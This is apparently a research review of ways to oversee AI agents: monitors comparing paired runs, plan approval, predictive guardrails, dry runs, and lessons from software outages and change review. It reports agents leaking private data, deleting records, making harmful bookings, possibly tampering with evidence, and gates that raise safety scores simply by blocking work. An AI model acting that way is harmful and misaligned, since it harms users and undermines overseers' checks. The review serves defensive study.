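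The rule that the assistant breaks concerns pairs of runs. Write task(t) for what the user asked for in run t, D(t) for the information she allowed the agent to use, and out(t) for what it disclosed. The rule says that, for any two runs t and t′,

if task(t) = task(t′) and D(t) = D(t′), then out(t) = out(t′)

A single run can never break this rule, because its output always matches itself. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore cannot catch any violations. The loan summaries in the MONA experiments posed the same problem, because their bias showed only when the researchers changed the applicant's nationality and compared the results.

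Pandey and colleagues gave nine language models ten versions of the meeting example, each repeated three times. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked anything in the leaking runs. The ninth blocked something in 3 of 30 leaking runs, but also in 1 of 30 harmless ones. When the same models saw both runs together, eight identified the problem all 30 times and the other identified it 17 times. All nine blocked an obvious leak every time, so they were not approving everything.

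Comparing runs can also produce false alarms. Pandey and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked the reasons for a user's absence. Their first analysis appeared to find a hidden signal because the software counted an irrelevant difference in wording, even though the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions. After correcting the error, they found no leak in 80 runs.

A monitor could instead block every disclosure after the agent has read private information, but this would stop a lot of harmless work. It is more practical to give the scheduling assistant only a list of free times, so that its choice cannot depend on anything else. However, the assistant then can't use the private details even when they would help the user, for example to leave her time to recover after a difficult interview.

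### Approving a plan instead of each step

Reviewers who see one action at a time can miss how the steps fit together, so another option is to show them the whole plan first. *Osprey* (2025) describes an agent for controlling particle accelerators that writes a complete plan before it calls any tools. The operator can then approve, edit or reject individual steps. Claude Code users reject plans more often than commands, which suggests that people may also pay more attention to plans.

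Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that users should approve a desired outcome before the operations that produce it, because they may not be able to tell from a record of 47 approved operations where those operations lead. In one of Huang's examples, a Replit coding agent deleted 1,206 executives' records after eight days of mostly acceptable work. Huang attributes this to many unchallenged operations. But the deletion was probably a violation visible in that single action, which a gate on deletions could have stopped, so the invoice case supports the argument better.

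Even so, approving a plan at the start would not have prevented the invoice breach. The agent would have honestly planned to calculate the totals, save them in report.csv and send that file to the auditor, because it read the vendor's note only after it had started. Its final request still matched the last step of that plan, so a system that compared only the names of the steps would have let the email through. To catch the breach, the system would also have had to check that the file contained only totals.

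Plans also change for innocent reasons. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may learn which files or tools it needs only after seeing intermediate results, and that permission to do a task one way does not necessarily cover doing it another way. For example, an agent might plan to analyse invoices on the company's own computers, then switch to an online service. The totals may be the same, but an outside company now has the data.

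A strict solution is to cancel the approval when the plan changes. The system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties each approval to a particular version of the plan and the current state of the data, and lets the agent use it only once. If the target, a value or the plan changes, the agent needs a new approval. This protects the user from an agent that gets approval for one thing and does another, but it can cause needless refusals. In one test from *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), a change to a field that the agent had never read caused three or four refusals for each of five models.

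Plan approval could still save reviewers work. Suppose a task has twelve steps, each with an independent 10% chance of changing. The plan would stay unchanged only about 28% of the time. But if each changed step requires one new approval, the reviewer would get an average of 1.2 further requests after approving the plan, instead of twelve requests. She would also know that each new request was for a step that differed from the plan she had approved. Plan approval would no longer save work if the agent revised most of its steps, as it might in an investigation where each result determines what to do next.

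For such work, a reviewer can approve limits on a plan and let the agent choose the steps. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that asks a person to approve a series of experiments at once. The approval covers which samples the agent may use, its objective, the number of injections and the method. Software then checks each experiment against these limits without asking the person again. The agent can respond to its results, but the person no longer judges whether each experiment is worth doing.

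Zhou and Zhang suggest approving access in stages. The user would first let the agent explore with limited access to help it find a workable plan. The agent would then need further approval only for actions beyond its existing permissions. In the invoice case, it could read the invoices and propose how to calculate the totals before it had permission to email anyone. When it later asked to send the file, the reviewer would still need to know what was in it.

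The checks that follow approval of a plan also vary. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), accepting a plan does not let the agent carry it out by whatever method it chooses. In her answer, the user also selects how Claude Code will handle later actions, and she can choose to approve each edit herself. The system in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) prompts the agent to resolve important ambiguities before it carries out a plan, and to review any major changes before it reports back. The user can learn from that review that the agent departed from the plan, but if it has already emailed the invoice rows, it is too late for her to refuse.

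## Whether models can predict an action's effects before it runs

A record of earlier steps can show what went into a file, but not what will happen when a script runs. A gate can use a world model to predict the resulting state. Researchers call this kind of gate a *predictive guardrail*. If its predictions are good, the online shop's developer doesn't have to work out what cleanup.sql will do.

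### From a forecast to a decision

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets up Python for a new project by changing the version the operating system uses. The project's code now runs, so the change looks like a harmless upgrade. But other programs relied on the old version, and the user may have to reinstall the system.

Their guardrail, SafePred, tries to catch such actions in five steps:

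1. A language model turns the operator's safety documents into a list of rules.
2. When the agent proposes an action, a second model, acting as the world model, receives the current screen, the action, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps.
3. It writes a short-term forecast of how the screen will change, and a long-term one of whether the action will help the task, create an obstacle that nobody can undo, or lead away from the user's goal.
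4. It lists the rules that these outcomes would break, and a formula turns the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is at or below a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise the agent receives the forecast with some advice, revises its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check.

SafePred was tested with an agent based on GPT-4o. On 100 computer tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark, it raised the share in which the agent followed the rules from 87.0% to 99.0%. On WASP, a set of prompt injection attacks, the share rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard, which judges an action only by the current state, reached 93.0% on OS-Harm and 92.9% on WASP.

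Little of this is evidence of long-range foresight. The researchers class every WASP attack as a short-term risk. On the OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, the agent followed the rules 93.2% of the time without a guardrail and 100% of the time with SafePred. The published rates imply 44 such tasks, so the difference is three tasks. With general safety instructions in its prompt, the agent also followed the rules every time, but it completed almost none of the tasks. The paper says the agent completed 35% of these tasks with SafePred, but its other figures imply 25%, compared with 22.7% without a guardrail.

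SafePred was also barely better than its rivals at judging individual steps. On recorded WASP sessions, it labelled 90.6% of steps correctly, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard. Its lead in completed WASP tasks was much larger, at 97.6% to 76.2%. That lead therefore probably comes more from the advice SafePred gives after a refusal than from better judgement about what to refuse.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar guardrail for agents that operate phones. The guardrail first checks the user's request, then describes the screen each tap would lead to and labels the tap safe or unsafe. It was tested on 250 phone tasks with GPT-5.1 as the agent. The published scores imply that with the guardrail, the agent completed about 13% of high-risk tasks, down from 37%, but refused about 22% of low-risk tasks, up from 1%.

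Yu and colleagues also tested how much the world model's special training mattered. They used a penalty score that weights harmful completions four times as heavily as needless refusals. An agent based on Qwen3-VL, a small open model, scored 0.347 with no guardrail. The score fell to 0.170 with an ordinary copy of the same model as the guard, and to 0.135 with the trained world model. About five-sixths of the improvement could therefore be achieved without the special training.

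The trained model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 72.7% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for people. But predicting a screen is different from recognising harm. Other researchers trained a version of Qwen3-VL only to predict screens. It did this slightly better than the original model, but in another test it found only 51% of unsafe sessions, compared with 64% for the original.

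The system in *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes its forecasts in numbers rather than words. It keeps a compact numerical summary of the session, predicts how the proposed action will change that summary, and calculates one score for immediate danger and another for danger that is building up. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds. On sessions similar to its training data, it flagged 96.3% of unsafe sessions and 3.7% of safe ones, and it intervened an average of 3.6 steps before the first harmful action. On three other benchmarks, it flagged 74% to 77% of unsafe sessions and 10% to 29% of safe ones.

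Lin and colleagues tested SafePred on the sessions where DreamGuard did best. SafePred flagged 37.0% of the unsafe sessions and 44.4% of the safe ones, which is worse than flagging sessions at random. The test used recorded sessions, so SafePred's advice could not change what the agent did, and Lin and colleagues were promoting a rival system. Still, the gap between this result and the one SafePred's developers reported, like the gap between the two tests of Auto-review, is a reason to distrust catch rates that only a system's own developers have measured.

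### Testing the forecast apart from the result

Most of these experiments compare an agent with a guardrail to one without, so they can't show whether the forecasts caused the improvement. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the forecasts, their use and the results separately.

They compared three settings. In the first, the agent acted without any forecast. In the second, it could query a world model about an action but was free to ignore the forecast. In the third, a gate sent each eligible action to the world model and returned the action to the agent for revision if the forecast showed too much risk. The agents worked on digital tasks, such as filing a compliance report, and on simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan. In the main comparison, the same model served as agent and world model.

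The table shows results without forecasts and then with forced checking. The digital scores run from 0 to 100, and the safety score falls when an agent crosses limits on tools, files or information. The last column gives the percentage of household tasks that the agent completed and that also passed the safety checks.

| Model | Digital safety | Digital completion | Household tasks done safely |
|---|---|---|---|
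| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

Forced checking made all four models safer on digital tasks, though two of them completed noticeably less. On household tasks, only Gemini improved, and the declines in the other three may be noise. When forecasts were optional, GPT-5.6-Terra's rate on household tasks fell from 27.5% to 22.0% even though it never requested a forecast. Forced checking also used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) on digital tasks and 3.2 times as many on household tasks.

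Optional forecasts did little to make the agents safer. On digital tasks, two models became slightly safer and two slightly less safe. The agents asked for a forecast in 25% to 47% of these tasks and usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate of replacing an unsafe action with a safe one never exceeded 20%.

To test the forecasts, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the first part of recorded sessions. Each model judged whether the proposed action was risky and whether particular later actions would be, up to five steps ahead on digital tasks and two on household tasks. The researchers measured overall accuracy and recall, which is the share of risky actions a model identifies. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that calls every action safe is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero.

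Several models' recall dropped sharply beyond the current action, while their accuracy stayed fairly steady. The drop was uneven, and some models recovered at later steps. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, had comparatively stable recall when it judged later risks directly. But a company that chose its world model by overall accuracy could easily pick one that misses most later risks.

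To tell whether the agent's action four steps from now will be risky, however, a model must guess what the agent will decide in the meantime as well as what its actions will do. A model could predict every effect of cleanup.sql and still fail the test because it didn't expect the agent to email the results to a stranger. The drop in recall is therefore good evidence that models give poor early warning, but weaker evidence that they misjudge the effects of the current action.

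Zhao and colleagues then corrupted the forecasts to test whether the forecasts' content mattered. When they replaced the world model's explanations with unrelated text, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score on digital tasks rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

The forecasts may still have been useful, because in four of the five kinds of corruption the gate kept the world model's original verdict on each action, and only the information sent to the agent changed. The result therefore shows that an agent can become safer without knowing why the gate refused its action, but not that the gate would work equally well if it refused the wrong actions. Gemini became less safe under three of these corruptions, so some agents seem to benefit from the explanation.

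The fifth corruption also reversed the verdicts, so the gate blocked actions the world model rated safe and allowed those it rated risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a gate can raise the safety score just by obstructing the agent's work.

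Part of the benefit of these guardrails may come from refusal itself, which makes the agent slow down, try another route or give up. A gate that refused the same number of actions at random would measure that part, but the experiment did not include one.

Forecasts can also give false assurance. In one session, an agent asked for a forecast before filing a compliance report. The world model predicted no risk, the agent filed the report unchanged, and the evaluator recorded a breach of the access rules. In a household task, the gate stopped an agent from pouring water next to a live power strip and recommended switching the strip off, but the strip had no working switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model predicted the same hazard but rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed the action.

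### Agents that can recognise a harm and still cause it

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had already seen all the information they needed to foresee a harm. In one task, a user asks an agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The agent can see the danger only by combining the two pages.

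The benchmark contains 600 such scenarios, each paired with a harmless version, such as a tub at 32 °C. When the task required the agent to visit both pages, general-purpose open and flagship models made the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user's request included one sentence stating the danger, the range fell to 1.1% to 22.0%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1-sol never exceeded 3.6%, though some of their configurations also failed to complete much of the harmless work.

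The researchers then showed some of the models the pages from each task and asked whether the booking should proceed or stop. When the models could reason before answering, they chose to stop 90% to 97% of the harmful bookings and 9% to 15% of the harmless ones. When they acted as agents on the same pages, they went ahead with 18% to 51% of the harmful bookings. As reviewers, they chose to stop 81% to 89% of those same bookings.

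This supports having a separate reviewer, even one that is no more capable than the agent. A reviewer has the relevant pages together and only one question to answer, while an agent is working to finish a job and may have read the crucial fact many steps ago. Asking the agent itself helped much less. When Zhou and colleagues paused one model just before it confirmed the booking and asked whether the action should go ahead, harmful bookings fell by 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 points with it. The model answered "stop" to only 2% to 14% of harmful bookings when the fact about the person was in an email it had read earlier.

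A reviewer with the reasoning models' rates would gain the shop between about $300,000 and $395,000 on the 10,000 requests, before the cost of review. But the shop could not expect those rates for cleanup.sql. For the spa booking, the researchers had picked out the relevant pages, which contained both facts, so the reviewer only had to compare 40 with 38. The developer's screen doesn't show how the database will treat the orders linked to a deleted account, so a reviewer who combined everything on it perfectly could still miss the harm.

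### A limit on the probability of harm

A world model that gives a single forecast can be confidently wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose considering many theories of how the world works and giving extra attention to those that predict harm.

They compare this to a committee whose members hold different theories. All the theories fit the evidence, and one is correct. If the committee averages its members' predictions, the others may outweigh the correct member. If it adopts the most alarming prediction, it can't underestimate the danger, but one eccentric member could block everything. They propose weighting each prediction by how plausible its theory is.

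Write w(τ) for the probability of theory τ given the evidence so far, and h(τ) for the probability of harm that τ predicts for the proposed action. The guardrail selects the cautious theory τ′ that maximises

w(τ)·h(τ)

and refuses the action if h(τ′) is too high. For the correct theory τ*, the researchers prove that, after enough observations,

h(τ*) ≤ h(τ′)

With enough evidence, the correct theory becomes the most probable one. If another theory's probability multiplied by its predicted harm is then at least as large as the correct theory's, it must predict at least as much harm, because its probability is no higher.

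Suppose there are three theories about what cleanup.sql will do to the shop's orders:

| Theory | Probability | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database keeps every order | 70% | 1% | 0.007 |
| It loses a few orders with unusual records | 25% | 4% | 0.010 |
| It deletes each account's orders too | 5% | 90% | 0.045 |

The average prediction is a 6.2% chance of harm, but the guardrail uses the last theory's 90% and blocks the script. If further evidence lowered that theory's probability to 0.5% and raised those of the first two to 75% and 24.5%, the second theory would have the largest product and the guardrail would use its 4%. If the last theory were still the correct one, 4% would be far too low. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it holds only after enough observations and doesn't specify how many are enough.

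The proof also assumes that the correct theory is among those considered and starts with a probability above zero. The observations must be independent samples from the same source, which is unrealistic for an agent whose actions change the system it observes. Bengio and colleagues also give results for other kinds of data. In general, their bounds hold only with some probability, and greater certainty makes them looser. Someone must also specify what counts as harm, and a computer must be able to estimate the probabilities of a huge number of theories. An agent might tamper with the evidence so that the system records no harm when harm has occurred.

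Later work has developed the idea into a proposal called Scientist AI, a powerful predictor with no goals. *AI Safety* (2026) describes it as a check on consequential actions such as installing a software patch. The predictor would estimate an action's benefits, harms and uncertainty, and the surrounding system would compare these estimates with fixed thresholds. Training would not reward the predictor for causing the events it predicts.

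*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) adds theorems about a guardrail that withholds an output if it would raise the odds of harm too far above the odds from doing nothing. If the limit were a doubling of the odds, the guardrail would withhold an output that raised the chance of harm from 1% to 2%. For an agent, the system also needs a cautious default action. As with Overman and Bayati's method, doing nothing may not be safe.

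These are theories and designs, whereas SafePred, SeerGuard and DreamGuard are working prototypes. Each prototype relies on one model's forecast instead of a weighted set of theories, so the bound doesn't apply to any of them. DreamGuard sets its thresholds statistically to limit false alarms on sessions like those used for calibration, not to limit missed harm.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that a guardrail would have to be as intelligent as the agent it checks. If people had such a system and trusted it, they would have little reason to use the untrusted agent. This objection is weaker when the trusted system can only predict effects, because people would still need an agent to act. The paper also argues that sometimes the only way to judge an action's harm is to carry it out. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026)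 uses the reasoning behind Rice's theorem to show that no guardrail can be perfect.

### Trying the action on a copy

If running an action is the best way to learn what it does, the shop can first run it somewhere harmless. In a *dry run*, the system runs cleanup.sql on a copy of the database and compares the copy before and after. The copy applies the database's own rules, so no model has to predict how a change to one table affects the others. If those rules delete the order history, the comparison will show the missing orders.

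Zhao and colleagues tested dry runs on their digital tasks. They ran each proposed action in a sandbox that matched the current state and gave the gate the observed result instead of a forecast. Gemini's safety score was 82.4 with dry runs and 72.2 with forecasts, and it completed slightly more tasks with dry runs. Dry runs did not improve the safety scores of the other two models tested. Qwen scored 84.7 with dry runs and 85.1 with forecasts, and GLM scored 73.8 with dry runs and 74.5 with forecasts.

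Seeing an action's real result therefore did not reliably make the whole session safer. Each dry run covered one action and could reveal only problems that the available safety checks detected, so it could miss a violation that builds up over several actions. The experiment also doesn't show how well dry runs work on a company's systems, where the copy used for testing is likely to differ from the real system.

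Every copy differs from the live system, but it is faithful enough if none of the differences could change the effects that matter to the reviewer. The same copy can therefore be good enough for one question and useless for another. To find out whether cleanup.sql will delete orders, the shop needs the same data, deletion rules and version of the database software, but it doesn't need any customers. To find out whether the script will stall the checkout, it needs realistic traffic and the other programs that compete for the same tables.

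Actions that reach outsiders are harder to reproduce in a sandbox. The sandbox has to intercept emails and payments so that the test doesn't cause the harm it is meant to reveal. It can show which message the agent would send and to whom, but not what the recipient would do with it, so the reviewer still depends on a forecast for that.

The shop could check its copy of the database by replaying past changes whose results it already knows. If an old update slowed the live database but not the copy, the copy predicts slowdowns poorly, though it may still predict data loss well. The copy must also be recent, since a script that was harmless this morning may delete orders that arrived this afternoon.

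A dry run is less reliable when a script is designed to hide what it does. The script can check the server's name, or whether any customers are connected, and delete the orders only on the live system. The shop can reduce this danger by limiting the live run to the changes made in the dry run, such as 1,200 deleted accounts and no deleted orders.

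## How approval of changes has worked in software, networks and laboratories

Engineers were approving changes whose effects they could not fully predict long before AI agents existed. Some companies send every significant change to a change advisory board, whose members come from outside the team that wrote it. Others have a colleague on the same team read it. Laboratory safety committees approve experiments whose results nobody knows yet. The records of these systems are evidence of what approval achieves when even experts cannot fully predict the results.

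### Outside approval and failed changes

In *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), DORA, a research team at Google Cloud, examined whether outside approval makes software releases safer. It surveyed almost 1,000 people who worked in or closely with technology teams. The survey covered the main application each person worked on, including its change failure rate, the share of changes that degraded the service and needed a repair.

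DORA found no evidence that formal approval by a board or senior manager was associated with a lower failure rate. Respondents whose organisations required it were 2.6 times more likely to be in the group with the worst overall performance. The median failure rate in that group was 46–60%, compared with 0–15% in every other group. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim had also found no correlation between outside approval and failure rates, and concluded that such approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all".

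The survey is weak support for that conclusion because it covered each organisation at only one point in time. DORA says that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so frequent failures may lead companies to set up boards rather than result from them. DORA also recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, and acknowledges that they probably came from organisations familiar with DevOps, an approach that favours small, frequent and automated releases. Such respondents may be inclined to see a board as an obstacle.

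DORA argues that approvals cause failures by slowing releases, so that teams bundle more changes into each one, and its data supported this. But bundling also raises the measured failure rate, which is the share of releases that fail, even when the code contains no more faults. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of causing a failure. A team that releases thirty changes separately will see about 1% of its releases fail. If it waits for a monthly board meeting and releases all thirty together, the release will fail about 26% of the time. The real harm in bundling is that engineers have to work out which of the thirty changes caused the failure.

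A brief slowdown and a lost database also count equally in the failure rate. In the online shop's 10,000 requests, a board that stopped all ten harmful actions would save $500,000 but lower the failure rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. A survey that reports failure rates in bands about 15 points wide could not detect that change. DORA's findings give good reason to doubt that outside approval prevents ordinary failures, but they provide little evidence about rare disasters.

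DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests to catch errors early. It also suggests automatic limits, such as blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it.

### Twice as many changes and less human review

AI coding tools have strained this kind of peer review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. Active developers each submitted an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

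The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and about half were still approved by a human without comment. These figures imply that people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but that about nine times as many received no human review.

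The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. If human review had been stopping many harmful changes, more damage should have got through and reverts should have become more common. The share of pull requests accepted fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as nearly flat. They interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The results do not show that review is useless, because AI reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for.

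Revert rates can also miss a lot of harm. A revert happens only if someone notices the problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. If the shop's order search let customers read each other's addresses, it might be months before anyone noticed, and the developer would then probably add the missing check and keep the search. Bug fixes per developer at the company grew 2.6-fold, He and colleagues estimate, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. However, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

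The number of reverts per developer also grew by an estimated 40%. Reverts fell as a share of all changes only because the number of other changes grew faster. If a company makes twice as many changes with the same failure rate, its customers experience twice as many failures.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people made with AI help were closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the typical project merges almost nothing without review, whether a person or an agent wrote it. It calculates a rate for each project so that a few huge projects don't dominate the result.

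Among projects that skip reviews, the no-review rate for agents' changes was 69% for tests and 25% for bug fixes. Maintainers seem to save their attention for changes they consider risky. This is sensible if they can recognise the risky ones, but a faulty test can later let a defect through.

### Meta's outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, services run by Facebook, now called Meta, went down for about six hours. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that engineers had been doing routine maintenance on the backbone, the network that connects its data centres. One of them issued a command to assess available capacity, which instead took down every connection in the backbone. An audit tool was supposed to stop such commands, but a bug kept it from working.

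Nobody outside Facebook can tell whether a careful reviewer would have seen the danger, because the company did not publish the command and declined to give Communications of the ACM more detail. Facebook had built a tool to catch commands like this one, so its engineers had evidently foreseen this kind of accident, even though a command meant to measure capacity would have sounded harmless, as if it only read data. The outage is therefore better evidence that a safeguard can fail than that experts could not have predicted the harm.

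The failure then spread to the systems that engineers needed to repair it. Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, could no longer reach the data centres. They therefore withdrew the routes to themselves, and the rest of the internet could not find Facebook. Engineers lost their normal access to the data centres and many of their internal tools. Security measures against intruders also slowed the repair, but Facebook still considered the protection worth the delay. The company had practised recovering from major failures, but never from the loss of the whole backbone. Its services came back without another collapse.

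In *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, the Meta engineer Richard (2022) described how the company took all its backbone routers out of service at once. If separate software had prevented anyone from doing this to more than a few routers at a time, the same mistaken command would have done much less harm, even with a broken audit tool.

### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, had a major outage on 18 November 2025. According to Cloudflare (2025), it began with a change intended to improve security:

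1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed a database's permissions so that users could see the details of some tables they could already use indirectly.
2. Every five minutes, another system queried the same database to build a file of traits that help to distinguish bots from people. Its query did not specify which part of the database to search, so it now returned duplicates.
3. Cloudflare's systems sent the oversized file to machines across the whole network.
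4. The software that handled traffic had a limit of 200 traits. When it read a file with more, it crashed.

A reviewer looking at the permissions change would have seen a reasonable improvement unrelated to bots or web traffic. To foresee the outage, she would have had to know about the condition missing from the query, the limit of 200 and what the software did when a file exceeded it. Cloudflare had all these facts, but they were spread over several systems. More time to read the change would not have helped much unless something prompted her to look for the connection.

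Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually, but the harm appeared in a different system, and the faulty file went everywhere at once. The gradual change made the problem harder to diagnose because the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to go down too.

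The first errors reached customers at 11:28. An automated test detected the problem three minutes later, but engineers did not focus on restoring the old file until 13:37. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were working by 17:06. InfoQ (2026) puts the disruption at about two hours and ten minutes, but Cloudflare's timeline implies that the main failure lasted about three hours.

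The limit on the file's size kept the software from using too much memory, but it made the outage worse because nobody had ensured that the software would keep running when a file exceeded it. A safer design would have rejected the new file and kept using the old one. Engineers who set a limit also need to decide what happens when something reaches it.

### The disputed outage at Amazon

The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, caused a 13-hour interruption at the company's cloud business in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the agent decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used. Amazon denies that AI was the cause. It blames access permissions that someone had set up wrongly, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also says that the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud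 costs in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem.

An Amazon spokesperson, quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, said Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default. But according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, one of the newspaper's unnamed sources said engineers had let the agent work without intervention. The source called the outages "entirely foreseeable".

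These accounts differ on what to call the cause, but an agent could have made the change using permissions it should not have had. Neither describes a reviewer who approved an action she did not understand, and if the source is right, nobody reviewed the action at all. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether reviewers can foresee what an action will do, though it shows why an organisation should not rely on an approval step that its users can switch off. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, but it has not published evidence of how well this works.

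An approval gate on an AI agent's actions also does not cover harm caused by a person acting on the agent's advice. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes several outages of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, including one that blocked checkout for six hours. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that the cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-written code.

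### What a laboratory review approves

A biosafety committee can approve an experiment without predicting what it will find. Researchers tell the committee which organisms and genes they will use, what they will do with them and who will do the work. The committee judges whether the procedures, training and containment suit the risk. Researchers can work with harmless bacteria on an open bench, but a dangerous virus that spreads through the air may require a sealed laboratory with filtered air. Chemical safety reviewers similarly consider quantities, heat, ventilation, waste and substances that must not mix.

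A committee reviewing research approves conditions that should keep people safe over a range of possible results, because it could approve hardly any research if it had to foresee the results. This is close to the view that limits can replace foresight, and it has the same weakness, since the committee has to infer the risks of something new from what people know about similar things.

That inference can fail. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that adding a single gene to the mousepox virus made it lethal to mice that normally resist it. Even if containment keeps such a virus inside a laboratory, the knowledge of how to make one can still spread, which caused concern because mousepox is related to smallpox.

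Automated laboratories can divide the work in a similar way. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, software checks an agent's experiments against limits that a person has approved. Such software can reliably refuse an injection beyond the approved number, but it cannot recognise that two permitted substances will react dangerously unless someone has given it a rule or model that covers the reaction. The person who approves a series of experiments therefore still has to think about dangerous combinations, even if she leaves the individual steps to the agent.

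### Releasing a change in stages

When engineers cannot foresee a change's effects, they often make it in stages. They apply it to a small part of the system, watch what happens, and then extend or reverse it. Unlike a dry run on a copy, this tests the change on real customers and traffic, so it may harm a few people to protect the rest.

Cloudflare adopted this approach for most configuration changes after its outages. A system called Snapstone packages each change, releases it gradually, monitors the network's health and automatically reverses the change if something goes wrong. For one of its services, Cloudflare starts with customers on its free plan. Cloudflare says the change behind the November outage would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the failure. This is plausible because the errors appeared quickly and were easy to measure, but it is the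 company's own judgement, and the event has not recurred.

How much a trial reveals depends on its size and on how common the harm is. If a change harms each customer independently with probability r, a trial on n customers includes at least one harmed customer with probability

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose the online shop has 100,000 customers and tries a new checkout page on 100 of them. If the page fails for one customer in 50, the trial has an 87% chance of including at least one failure, which could let the shop withdraw the page before it fails for about 2,000 customers. If the page fails for one customer in 1,000, the chance is only about 10%, and the shop would need to try it on about 3,000 customers to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem. Missing the problem may be acceptable if the page is just slow, but not if it reveals someone's address.

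A software team also has to recognise when a change causes harm. In Cloudflare's outage, the newer version of its traffic software produced errors, but an older version kept running and scored every visitor as a bot. Websites that used these scores to block bots could turn away real people. A monitor that counted only errors would not have detected this.

Some effects appear after the trial has ended. A mistake in the shop's billing code may not matter until the end of the month, and a deleted order history may go unnoticed until a customer asks for a refund. A longer trial would catch more of these problems but would also delay every good change. Delay is a particular problem for Cloudflare's bot file because attackers change their methods quickly.

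Other effects cannot be reversed or confined to the trial. Undoing a change does not make disclosed addresses private again, and some failures appear only at a larger scale. A page that doubles the load on the database may work well for 10% of customers but bring down the checkout at 80%. If the trial group shares a database or network with everyone else, a mistake that affects only 100 customers' records can still stop the whole shop.

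### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Agents act too fast for most of these practices. Cloudflare's permissions change took 23 minutes to cause its first errors. Watching each of the 720 boundary-crossing requests in OpenAI's snapshot for that long, one after another, would take engineers 276 hours. They could test many changes at once or group the requests into larger releases, but would then have trouble telling which change caused a failure. Automated monitoring requires less attention, but an agent that needs the result of one action before choosing the next still has to wait.

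Speed also affects repairs. During the Cloudflare outage, engineers who knew the systems took about two hours to find the file that caused it. He et al. cite research suggesting that AI tools weaken developers' understanding of their code. If agents write most of a system and few people read it, diagnosis could take longer even if each change is as reliable as before.

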